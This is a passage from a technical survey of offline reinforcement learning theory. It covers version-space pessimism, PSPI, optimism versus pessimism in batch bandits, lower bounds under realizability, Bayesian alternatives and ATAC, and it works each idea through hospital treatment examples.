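Ordinary regression doesn't need this correction because the noise in the labels is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their ranking, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Here each candidate makes its own labels, so the noise can differ between candidates. With a simulator, the learner could draw two independent next states for each action and estimate the error from the pair, but an offline record normally contains only one.

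Without completeness, the correction can fail. Suppose every function in the class values the action at 7. For a function with the correct next-state values of 0 and 10, both terms are 29, so the estimated error is 0, although the true squared error is 4.

The version space of π contains every function whose estimated error is at most a threshold ε:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{E}(f,\pi) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

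Each policy has its own version space, because the targets depend on what the policy would do next. The algorithm finds the lowest starting value in each version space and picks the policy for which this is highest:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0, \pi).$$

Here s₀ is the starting state and Π is the set of policies under consideration. The minimizing function may be too high in some later states, since only its value at the start has to be low. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same algorithm for a general loss function, with binary cross-entropy as an alternative to squared error.

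The threshold must be large enough to keep the true Q^π in the version space of every policy π. Xie and colleagues set it to 139 V²ₘₐₓ log(|𝓕||Π|/δ)/n, plus a term for functions that the class can only approximate. Here Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and n is the number of records. With a million functions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the threshold exceeds V²ₘₐₓ when the data contain fewer than about 4,300 records, so every function passes the test.

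### Why the width of the version space limits the loss

Let π be any policy in Π that the learner would like to match. Write U(π) and L(π) for the highest and lowest starting values in π's version space. If every true value function is in its version space, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; U(\pi) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; U(\pi) - L(\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because J(π) is at most the highest value in π's version space, and J(π̂) is at least the lowest value in π̂'s. The second holds because the algorithm chose π̂ for having the highest minimum, so π's minimum can't be greater. The resulting bound is the width of π's version space at the starting state, which doesn't depend on how well the data cover π̂. In the outbreak, the coin flip's version space has a width of 0, so the learner does at least as well as the coin flip. The version space for always giving L has a width of 1, so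 the bound gives no useful guarantee about how the learner compares with that policy.

To turn the width into something that shrinks with more data, the proof uses an exact identity:

$$f(s_0,\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}^\pi f)(s,a)\big],$$

where d^π now weights π's visits by the discount factor. By definition, f(s, a) equals the reward, plus the discounted value of f one step later, plus the Bellman error at (s, a). Substituting this into itself along the path leaves the true return plus the discounted sum of the errors. The errors keep their signs, so an overestimate at one step can offset an underestimate at another. PEVI's bound adds up penalties that are never negative, which rules out any such offsetting.

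Every function in the version space has a small Bellman error on the data. Its root-mean-square error along π's path is at most √C times as large, where C measures coverage. With γ = 0.9, values between 0 and 10, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the data and C = 4, no starting value in the version space is wrong by more than 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1, so the width is at most 2.

The version space makes it unnecessary to calculate C for each policy. If the data contain little about the states a policy would visit, many functions with different values there pass the test, so the minimum falls. Estimating each policy's value and subtracting an error bound would be simpler, but Jiang and Xie point out that this requires knowing C, which depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

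### The guarantee and its assumptions

Xie and colleagues measure coverage by how well Bellman errors transfer from the data distribution μ to another distribution ν:

$$\mathscr{C}(\nu;\mu,\mathcal{F},\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

This coefficient is never larger than the maximum ratio ν(s, a)/μ(s, a), the quantity used in single-policy concentrability, and it can be much smaller. It can be small even when ν and μ cover entirely different states, provided no function in the class has much larger errors under ν than under μ.

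Their main result, Theorem 3.1, holds for any comparison policy π in Π and any constant C₂ ≥ 1. If realizability and completeness hold exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{on-support error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\min_{\nu:\,\mathscr{C}\le C_2}\sum_{s,a}(d^\pi\setminus\nu)(s,a)\big[\Delta f_\pi - \gamma \mathcal{P}^\pi\Delta f_\pi\big](s,a)}_{\text{off-support error}}.$$

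Here d^π \ ν = max(d^π − ν, 0) is the part of π's visits that ν leaves out. The function Δf_π is the difference between the functions with the highest and lowest starting values in π's version space, and 𝓟^π Δf_π is its average one step later. If the data cover π with a coefficient of at most C₂, then ν can equal d^π and the off-support error is zero.

Otherwise there is a trade-off. Suppose a policy spends 90% of its time on states and actions that it visits about four times as often as the data do, and the other 10% on ones where that ratio is 10,000. If C₂ is about 4, the on-support error is twice what it would be under perfect coverage, and a tenth of the visits count as off-support. If C₂ is 10,000, nothing is off-support, but the on-support error is 100 times what it would be under perfect coverage. The lower C₂ gives the tighter bound when the dataset is small, and the higher one does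 when it is huge. The algorithm doesn't need a value for C₂, which appears only in the proof, and the bound holds for every value at once. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, by contrast, uses such a cut-off in its algorithm and has to estimate the data distribution to apply it.

The off-support error can also be zero when the data don't cover π at all. For the coin flip in the outbreak, every visit is off-support, but the differences between the two functions at L and R cancel exactly.

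The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from μ and that realizability and completeness hold for every policy in Π. If realizability and completeness hold only approximately, the bound gains a term that more data can't reduce. Jiang and Xie need completeness only for the comparison policy, the one the learned policy is meant to match, and realizability for all the others. For those other policies, the lower bound only has to be valid, which it is as long as the true Q^π passes the test. Q^π predicts its own targets as well as any function can, so it passes even if completeness fails. An incomplete class makes the estimated errors of other functions too small, so extra functions pass and the estimate falls further, but this is harmful only for the comparison policy.

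According to Che, it is still an open question whether the assumptions can be weakened further, so that realizability for all policies is enough when the data cover only one good policy but consist of whole trajectories.

If a single behaviour policy in Π collected the data, that policy's coverage coefficient is 1. Given enough data, the learned policy therefore can't be much worse than the behaviour policy, even if the dataset covers other policies poorly.

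### The saving with linear features

Jin and colleagues' bound for PEVI contains a factor of d, the number of features, and Xie and colleagues' bound for the same kind of problem contains √d:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big],$$

where Σ_𝒟 is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The amount of data needed for a given bound therefore falls by a factor of d. With 100 features, a hundredth of the data is enough. The extra √d in PEVI's bound is the price of covering every next-state value function that the algorithm could have produced, since each contains a penalty that depends on a d-by-d matrix. The version space contains only linear functions, each with d coefficients.

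PEVI also needs a stronger assumption because it subtracts penalties. A linear function minus an elliptical penalty is no longer linear, so completeness for linear functions isn't enough, and the usual analysis requires the Bellman update of every possible function to be linear. Jiang and Xie show that this holds only in linear decision processes. The version-space algorithm doesn't subtract penalties from its functions, so it needs only ordinary completeness. It also works in principle when the learner has to find the right features in a list of candidates. PEVI doesn't apply in that case, because the combined class isn't linear.

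Xie and colleagues claim the improvement only for small, finite action sets. The conference version of their paper used greedy policies, and its proof contained a mistake. Correcting the proof directly would have made the bound grow with the number of actions, so they switched to softmax policies, which give every action some probability and favour those with higher scores. A softmax policy gets close to the best action only if its coefficients are large enough, and how large they must be depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. PEVI's bound does not depend on the number of actions.

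Jiang and Xie add a case in which the two methods differ more sharply. Suppose the outbreak hospital has many records of a third treatment whose features are the average of L's and R's. In a linear class, the third treatment's value is then the average of the two drugs' values, which is also the value of the coin flip. The hospital can therefore estimate the coin flip's value accurately from these records without learning which drug works. The version-space guarantee covers this case because it needs data only in the direction of π's average features. PEVI needs data in every direction that π visits, so its penalties for both L and R would stay large.

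### PSPI, a version that a computer can run

Finding π̂ exactly would mean working out the worst function for every policy in Π, which is impossible for any realistic policy class. Xie and colleagues therefore propose pessimistic soft policy iteration, or PSPI, which alternates between a critic that estimates values and an actor that improves the policy. It starts with the uniform policy π₁ and repeats two steps for T rounds:

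1. The critic computes f_t = argmin over f in 𝓕 of f(s₀, π_t) + λ𝓔(f, π_t).
2. The actor sets π_{t+1}(a | s) in proportion to π_t(a | s) exp(η f_t(s, a)) in every state.

The critic now minimizes a function's starting value plus λ times its Bellman error, with no hard limit on that error. The actor uses the multiplicative-weights update, which slightly raises the probability of high-value actions at each step. PSPI outputs a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

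In the outbreak, with η = 0.1, both functions give the initial coin-flip policy a value of 0.5. If the critic breaks ties by choosing the function that favours L, the actor raises L's probability to about 0.525. The function that favours R now gives the policy the lower value, 0.475, so the next update returns the policy to a coin flip. PSPI continues to alternate, and its mixture cures at least 48.75% of patients whichever function is correct. If the actor instead switched entirely to the drug with the higher value at each update, the critic would choose the opposite function each time and value every policy after the first at 0.

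The proof splits the loss against π in each round into three parts:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}[f_t(s,\pi)-f_t(s,\pi_t)]}_{\text{actor's regret}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\mathcal{B}^{\pi_t}f_t-f_t]}_{\text{Bellman error where }\pi\text{ goes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_t}}[f_t-\mathcal{B}^{\pi_t}f_t]}_{\text{overestimate of }\pi_t}\Big).$$

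Pessimism keeps the overestimate close to zero or below it, and coverage of π keeps the Bellman error small. Multiplicative weights guarantee that the actor's regret, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order Vₘₐₓ√(log|A|/T) in each state separately, where |A| is the number of actions, whatever functions the critic returns. The actor can't remove this regret by being greedy with respect to f_t, because the critic computes f_t only after the actor has committed to π_t.

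PSPI pays for its tractability with a slower rate. The true Q-function of π_t is one of the critic's candidates, and its estimated error is at most ε, so

$$f_t(s_0,\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f_t,\pi_t) \;\le\; J(\pi_t) + \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The critic can therefore overestimate π_t by up to λε, while its estimated Bellman error can be as large as Vₘₐₓ/λ + ε. Increasing λ raises the first bound and lowers the second, and the best choice leaves a loss of order ε^(1/3), compared with √ε under the hard limit. The policy after t rounds also depends on t different functions, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies grows with T, and ε grows like T/n. The total loss is roughly (T/n)^(1/3) + T^(−1/2), which is smallest when T is about n^(2/5) and then shrinks like n^(−1/5). With a million records, ignoring constants, the loss is about 0.06 after about 250 rounds, compared with 0.001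 at the n^(−1/2) rate. Halving the loss takes 32 times as much data at the n^(−1/5) rate, compared with four times as much at the n^(−1/2) rate.

The rate is better with linear features, because a sum of linear functions is still linear and the policy class doesn't grow with T. The loss then shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. The critic's objective also becomes a quadratic function of the d coefficients, so a computer can minimize it directly.

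### What a deep version would have to supply

With neural networks, the critic's step trains two networks against each other. One is trained to have a low starting value and low estimated Bellman error, while the other is trained to predict the first network's changing targets as well as possible. Jiang and Xie report some successes with such objectives but describe them as hard to tune. ATAC, the deep version of PSPI, uses ordinary bootstrapped updates for its critic, which Jiang and Xie argue breaks the guarantee. In a task with a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming fits the values of late steps first and then freezes them, so a penalty at the starting state can hardly influence them.

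PSPI's actor is also hard to implement. Its policy is a softmax over the sum of all earlier critics, so an exact implementation would have to store every critic, about 250 networks in the example with a million records. Practitioners normally train one separate policy network instead. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows that PSPI's proof doesn't carry over directly to such a network, because changing the network's parameters alters the policy in many states at once. Suppose one parameter raises the dose for both children and adults, and higher doses help children but harm adults. How far to raise the dose depends on the mix of children and adults the comparison policy would treat, but the records show only the mix in the dataset.

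They construct two one-decision problems with a shared policy class and show that any actor update based only on averages over the data fails in at least one of them. The actor's average regret there never falls below a fixed constant, even with infinite data, exact critics and bounded coverage. To avoid this, they assume that the critic's values are compatible with the directions in which the policy's parameters can move, which lets them prove guarantees for two new actor updates. One is a least-squares regression, and the other is designed to tolerate some incompatibility. When the data come from the comparison policy itself, the more tolerant update is closely related to plain imitation. These results all assume a pessimistic critic, so they don't solve the problem of training the actor and critic networks against each other.

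The same paper extends PSPI itself to large and continuous action sets. It replaces log|A| in the regret bound with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the comparison policy from the initial policy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If both policies are bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the divergence is 2, even though there are infinitely many actions. The divergence is infinite if the comparison policy always takes one exact action.

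A deep version would also need a way to choose λ. The proof's formula for λ depends on how well the function class approximates the true values, which nobody knows in advance. Trying out several settings would require interacting with the environment, which offline learning doesn't allow. In slides on their paper, Xie and colleagues list offline tuning as an open problem.

### Data without a reward for every step

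Some datasets have only one score for each trajectory, or people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The learner may then need data that cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering individual states and actions. If a policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each of its actions, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely to produce a given 50-step trajectory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for pairwise preferences that relies on coverage of a single policy's states and actions instead of whole trajectories. It also finds that learning may need an unreasonable amount of data if the objective is a nonlinear function of the whole trajectory.

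Version spaces can also help decide which comparisons to ask people for. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, analyse a method that keeps every return function consistent with the answers so far and finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value under each one. From these policies, it picks the two on which the remaining return functions disagree most and asks people to compare them. Pessimism limits the candidates to policies that could still be the best, and the method then chooses the most uncertain comparison among them. The analysis uses Xie and colleagues' coverage coefficient. In practice, Yang and colleagues replace the version space with several reward and value networks and apply a smaller discount factor where the value networks disagree most.

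## Proofs that pessimism is not the only option, and where it fails

The theorems so far show that pessimism works when the data cover a good policy, but not that other rules must do worse. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that, for bandits, optimism does as well as pessimism by the usual worst-case standard. This contrasts with the common view, also taken in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that offline optimism is counterproductive.

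### Two treatments and three rules

Suppose a hospital has given a standard treatment to 400 patients and a new treatment to four. The standard treatment is worth 0.5 on average, the new one is worth either 0 or 1, and each recorded reward has Gaussian noise with variance 1. Xiao and colleagues study rules that add m/√N to each treatment's average, where N is its number of records, and then pick the highest score. A negative m makes the rule pessimistic, and a positive m makes it optimistic. With m = −2, the new treatment loses 1 and the standard one loses 0.1, so the new treatment must look better by 0.9 before the hospital adopts it. The rules pick the worse treatment with these probabilities:

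| Rule | New treatment worth 0 | New treatment worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (m = −2) | 0.3% | 79% |
| Highest average (m = 0) | 16% | 16% |
| Optimistic (m = 2) | 79% | 0.3% |

The loss from a wrong choice is 0.5 in either case, so pessimism and optimism have the same worst expected loss, about 0.39. Picking the highest average has a worst expected loss of 0.08.

The general theorem fixes the number of records for each arm and allows any mean rewards between 0 and 1. With high probability, every arm's average is within some margin of its true mean, and the margin is widest for the arm with the fewest records. If no adjustment is larger than this widest margin, every score is within twice that margin of the true mean, so the chosen arm is worse than the best by at most four times that margin. This holds whether the adjustment is positive, negative or zero. No algorithm can do much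 better, because the other arms' records don't help determine whether the arm with the fewest records is slightly better or slightly worse than they are. All three rules are therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues' results, which cover only problems where C\* is below some limit. In the example, C\* is 1.01 if the new treatment is worthless and 101 if it is the better one. Pessimism fails in the second case, which a guarantee for problems with C\* up to 2 doesn't cover.

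Xiao and colleagues also prove that no offline rule can be close to the best on every problem, although such rules exist for online bandits. For every offline rule there is a problem on which it loses many times more than some other worst-case optimal rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data grow. In the example, picking the highest average fails about 60 times as often as pessimism when the new treatment is worthless. The ratio can exaggerate the practical difference, though. In the problems used for the proof, the two arms' means differ by at least 0.5, so with a hundred records of each arm any sensible rule is almost always right and both losses are tiny.

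### Which problems favour pessimism

Pessimism needs many records of at least one good arm. Optimism needs many records of every arm that is worse than some good arm, so that it can rule them out, which is much harder when there are many arms. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one each. Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 251/252.

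Upper bounds may not reflect actual losses, so the rules were also compared in simulations. With two arms, pessimism and optimism were each the best rule on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100%. These simulations assume that an arm's number of records is unrelated to its quality. In practice, doctors usually favour treatments that work, which would help pessimism further, but pessimism would tend to undervalue a promising drug that few patients have received.

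Xiao and colleagues then give a criterion that does single out pessimism. They divide the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when one already knows which arm is best. This difficulty is roughly 1/√N for the best arm, so it is 0.05 if the standard treatment is best and 0.5 if the new one is. In the example, the worst ratio is about 0.8 for pessimism, 1.6 for picking the highest average and 8 for optimism.

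In general, pessimism's ratio grows no faster than the square root of a logarithm, while the other rules' ratios can grow much faster. Suppose the best arm is better by 0.1 and the only other arm has a single record. A learner that picks the arm with the highest average will choose the wrong one at least 46% of the time, however many records the best arm has. Its expected loss therefore stays above 0.046, even as more records of the best arm bring the difficulty towards zero.

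Jin and colleagues' lower bound for PEVI weights the loss similarly, dividing it by the uncertainty along the optimal path. Such a weighting favors pessimism because it penalizes large losses less when the best arm has few records, which is exactly when pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues accordingly present their result as a characterization of pessimism, and the result gives no independent reason to prefer pessimism.

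### Penalizing uncertainty or penalizing change

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, defend pessimism with an argument about which problems are typical. They start from a bound for any learner that picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimated value Ĵ:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\Big(\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]\Big) + \max_{\pi}\big(\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big).$$

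One good policy that the learner doesn't underestimate by much is enough to make the minimum small, but the maximum is small only if the learner doesn't overestimate any policy by much. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and there is too little data to evaluate most of them. A learner without a penalty will then probably overestimate some bad policy and choose it. They don't prove that real tasks have these properties, but the argument fits Xiao and colleagues' simulations with many arms.

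They distinguish two kinds of penalty. An uncertainty-aware penalty, such as PEVI's, depends on how much data there is about an action. A proximal penalty depends on how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy:

$$\text{uncertainty-aware: } \kappa\,\Gamma(s,a), \qquad \text{proximal: } \kappa\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1. TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other.

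Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%. The total variation distance between their policy and one that always gives B is 0.8, however many records the hospital has. A proximal penalty based on this distance doesn't shrink as records accumulate, so the learner may not find the optimal policy even with infinite data. An uncertainty-aware penalty based on counts would halve each time the number of records quadrupled.

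A proximal penalty can also reduce learning to pure imitation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a share x of the probability to another action can gain at most x/(1 − γ), while the penalty rises by κx/(1 − γ)². Once κ reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 for γ = 0.99, the added penalty is at least as large as any possible gain.

Buckman and colleagues show that the proximal penalty is a special case of the uncertainty-aware one, with the uncertainty about every action set to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, regardless of the data. Any better estimate of the uncertainty gives a smaller penalty that is still valid. They conclude that uncertainty-aware penalties are strictly better. In 2020, however, they knew of no sound way to compute one for a neural network, so they still considered proximal penalties useful in deep learning.

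In their tests on a grid of 64 squares, the uncertainty-aware algorithm outperformed the proximal one. The proximal algorithm did somewhat better than imitation but didn't approach the optimum as the dataset grew to 200,000 transitions. They chose the penalty strengths by hand, so the tests don't show how the constants from the proofs would perform.

The experiments on four small video games used only a proximal version. It imitated near-optimal players well and did somewhat better than more random ones. In Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, while the algorithm with no penalty was close to optimal on moderately random data.

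### A barrier that pessimism does not remove

Chen and Jiang conjectured that learning can require an unreasonable amount of data even when the data cover every policy and the function class is realizable. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In the problems used for the proof, the class has only two functions and contains the true value function of every policy, and the coverage constant C is at most 16. Any algorithm still needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

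Their construction can be recast as a choice for a hospital. It can treat a patient itself, for an expected reward of 3/8, or refer the patient to a clinic chosen at random from a hidden list. Patients at listed clinics either recover fully, for a reward of 1, or don't recover, for a reward of 0. Patients at unlisted clinics either recover partially or don't recover, and the reward for a partial recovery is unknown. Ignoring discounting, there are two scenarios:

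| | Referral is worse | Referral is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clinics on the list | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of full recovery at a listed clinic | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of partial recovery at an unlisted clinic | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward for partial recovery | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of a referral | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The dataset samples listed and unlisted clinics equally. In both scenarios, 1/8 of the clinic records show a full recovery, 3/8 show a partial recovery and 1/2 show no recovery. The reward for a partial recovery would settle the question, but the dataset never includes it. Coverage doesn't require the dataset to include that reward, because no policy can send a patient to an unlisted clinic.

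The learner could use repeated records of the same clinic to tell the scenarios apart, but with enough clinics there are hardly any repeats. Some records show which clinic a referred patient went to, but not what happened there. The proof shows that with 10¹⁸ states, 50,000 records are too few to distinguish the scenarios reliably. An online learner could refer about fifty patients and see how many recover.

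Within each scenario, every clinic has the same value. If referral is worse, for example, a listed clinic is worth 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 and an unlisted one is worth 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The value function therefore doesn't depend on the list, and two functions, one for each scenario, are enough for realizability. Completeness would require a function for every possible list, because applying one scenario's Bellman operator to the other's value function gives different values to listed and unlisted clinics.

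The lower bound applies to every algorithm, including pessimistic ones. Xie and colleagues' version-space algorithm illustrates the failure. Suppose referral is worse, so every clinic is worth 1/4, but the wrong function values every clinic at 1/2. Compared with its own Bellman update, the wrong function is too high by 1/4 at listed clinics and too low by 1/4 at unlisted ones. These errors cancel over the dataset, and the second regression can't detect them because neither function in the class distinguishes between clinics. But patients the hospital refers only go to listed clinics, so the errors don't cancel for them.

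Both functions therefore stay in the version space no matter how much data there is. The lowest value for referral is always 1/4, so the algorithm's policy is to treat every patient in the hospital instead of referring them, which loses 1/8 per patient when referral is better. The low estimate never overstates the value of referral, but it doesn't help the hospital find the better option. An optimistic version would refer everyone and lose 1/8 per patient when referral is worse.

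Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data drawn from the states that actual policies visit, since one might object that real datasets don't contain states that no policy can reach. The amount of data must then grow either with roughly the cube root of the number of states, or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ). The construction adds layers of clinics so that policies reach the informative outcome with only a tiny probability. Both theorems assume that the data consist of separate transitions. Whole trajectories would show what happened to each referred patient, and Che lists a positive result for such data under the same coverage and realizability assumptions.

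### Averaging over plausible models

A Bayesian learner handles uncertainty by averaging. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible decision process a probability, and uses the dataset D to update it to a posterior. The Bayesian and worst-case objectives are

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_D} J_M(\pi),$$

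where J_M(π) is the value of π in process M and 𝓜_D is the set of processes that the posterior still considers possible. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so the Bayesian objective never gives a policy a lower value than the worst-case one, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out. It is also equivalent to a decision problem in which the learner's beliefs are part of the state, so the best policy may gather information after deployment.

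Suppose an old treatment cures 40% of patients. A new one works either for everyone or for no one, and the posterior probability that it works is 30%. With only one patient to treat, the old treatment is better both on average and in the worst case. With ten patients to treat in turn, the hospital can try the new treatment on the first and continue only if it works. This cures 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 5.52 patients on average, compared with 4 under the old treatment. But if the new treatment doesn't work, the expected number cured is only 3.6, so a learner that maximises the worst-case outcome would never try it.

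The Bayesian guarantee is an average over hospitals drawn from the prior, and in this example 70% of them would do slightly worse than if they had kept the old treatment. It also depends on the prior being right. If the new treatment worked in only 5% of hospitals, trying it would lower the average to 3.92. The worst-case guarantee holds for each hospital whose true process is in the plausible set, and that set can come from confidence intervals instead of a prior. Xiao and colleagues note that decision theorists have derived the worst-case rule from axioms that include an aversion to uncertainty. That justifies the rule for someone with that aversion, but a health service that runs hundreds of hospitals might reasonably care more about the average.

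*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) analyses a Bayesian algorithm that samples models from the posterior while it improves its policy. The sampled models make similar predictions where data are plentiful, so the policy can improve there without an explicit penalty. However, the guarantee covers only the average loss under the prior, not the loss in each decision process.

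*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids pessimism, and argues that pessimism may harm generalization because offline learners generalize better when they cover more states and actions. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that pessimism causes worse generalization. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) is partly pessimistic, since it shifts the posterior towards models that give the policy a low value. Its main theorem bounds how far the resulting estimate can exceed the policy's true return on average, and the bound is tighter when the set of plausible models is more likely to contain the true one.

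## ATAC: a deep algorithm derived from the theorems

Xie and colleagues guarantee that the learned policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy, but only for a well-chosen threshold. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (ATAC; Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) changes what the critic minimizes so that, in theory, this guarantee holds for every λ. PSPI's critic is trained to give the actor's policy a low value, while ATAC's is trained to give it a low advantage over the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues call their approach relative pessimism and the older one absolute pessimism.

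### A leader and a follower

ATAC is a Stackelberg game, a type of game from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses its move knowing how the follower will respond. Here the actor leads with a policy π, and the critic follows with a value function f. Both use the quantity

$$G(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big],$$

which compares, in the recorded states, the value that f gives to π's actions with the value it gives to the recorded ones. The game is

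$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} G(\pi,f_\pi), \qquad f_\pi = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; G(\pi,f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}_\mu(f,\pi),$$

where 𝓔_μ(f, π) is the average squared Bellman error under the data distribution. A large λ forces the critic to fit the data closely. A small λ lets it misfit the data in order to make the actor look bad.

In the earlier example, doctors give drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%. A is worth 0.5 on average and B 0.3, so the doctors average 0.46. Treatment has no later consequences, the records are unlimited, and the class contains every pair of values between 0 and 1. If the actor gives B to a share p of patients, then G = (p − 0.2)(f(B) − f(A)). If it gives less B than the doctors do, the critic lowers A's value and raises B's. With λ = 0.5, the actor does best by reducing B's share only slightly, to 18.4%, which averages 0.463. With λ = 6.25, it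 does best by not using B at all, which averages 0.5.

In the absolute version of the same game, the critic minimizes the policy's own value plus 0.5 times the Bellman error, and the actor maximizes the resulting value. The more a policy uses a drug, the more the critic lowers that drug's value, and it lowers A's value to 0 for any policy that gives A to at least 40% of patients. The actor does best by giving A to only 20% of patients and B to the other 80%. That policy earns 0.34, much less than the doctors' policy does.

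### Why the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy

Proposition 3 in Cheng and colleagues' paper assumes that the function class contains Q^π for every policy π in Π, and that Π contains the behaviour policy π_b. It doesn't assume completeness, or that the data cover any other policy.

The proof starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. In a recorded state, Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) is what one gains by following π immediately instead of taking the recorded action first. Averaged over the states that π_b visits, these gains equal the difference between the two policies' returns, multiplied by 1 − γ. The proof is then four lines long:

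$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big) &= G(\pi,Q^\pi)\\
&= G(\pi,Q^\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}_\mu(Q^\pi,\pi)\\
&\ge G(\pi,f_\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}_\mu(f_\pi,\pi)\\
&\ge G(\pi,f_\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because Q^π has no Bellman error. The third holds because f_π minimizes the critic's objective over a class that also contains Q^π, and the fourth because a squared error can't be negative. So the critic's estimate never exceeds the true advantage. The estimate for the behaviour policy π_b is 0 for any f, because its actions have the same distribution as the recorded ones. The actor can get an estimate of 0 by choosing π_b, so the policy it chooses has an estimate, and therefore a true advantage, of at least 0.

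Absolute pessimism lacks that fixed point. It can greatly underestimate the behaviour policy's value and then select another policy merely because the critic lowered that policy's value by less. This is why it selected the policy that gives B to 80% of patients in the example.

### Imitation as the most pessimistic case

At λ = 0 the critic ignores rewards and transitions. In the example, it assigns a value of 1 to the drug that the actor uses less than the doctors do and 0 to the other. G is then −|p − 0.2|, so the actor does best by copying the doctors exactly. With a sufficiently rich function class, the game resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them apart from real data. Imitation is the extreme case of relative pessimism, and raising λ lets the rewards influence the policy. Under absolute pessimism with λ = 0, the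 critic values every policy at 0, so the actor's objective is the same for all of them.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used deep method from 2020, also lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones, but it looks for a critic that does well against the best possible policy and then derives its policy from that critic. Cheng and colleagues show that, because of this reversal, removing the Bellman error from CQL's objective leaves a critic that gives all actions in a recorded state the same value, since a policy could exploit any difference. In the example, A and B would tie, and a policy choosing between them at random would earn 0.4, less than the doctors' 0.46.

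### What the guarantee costs with finite data

The version of ATAC in the proofs runs for K rounds and has the same structure as PSPI. In each round, the critic minimizes G plus λ times the estimated Bellman error, which includes the correction from the second regression. The actor then updates its policy with a no-regret oracle, which can be any update rule whose average regret against each comparison policy goes to zero as K grows, whatever functions the critic returns. The output π̄ is an equal mixture of all K policies.

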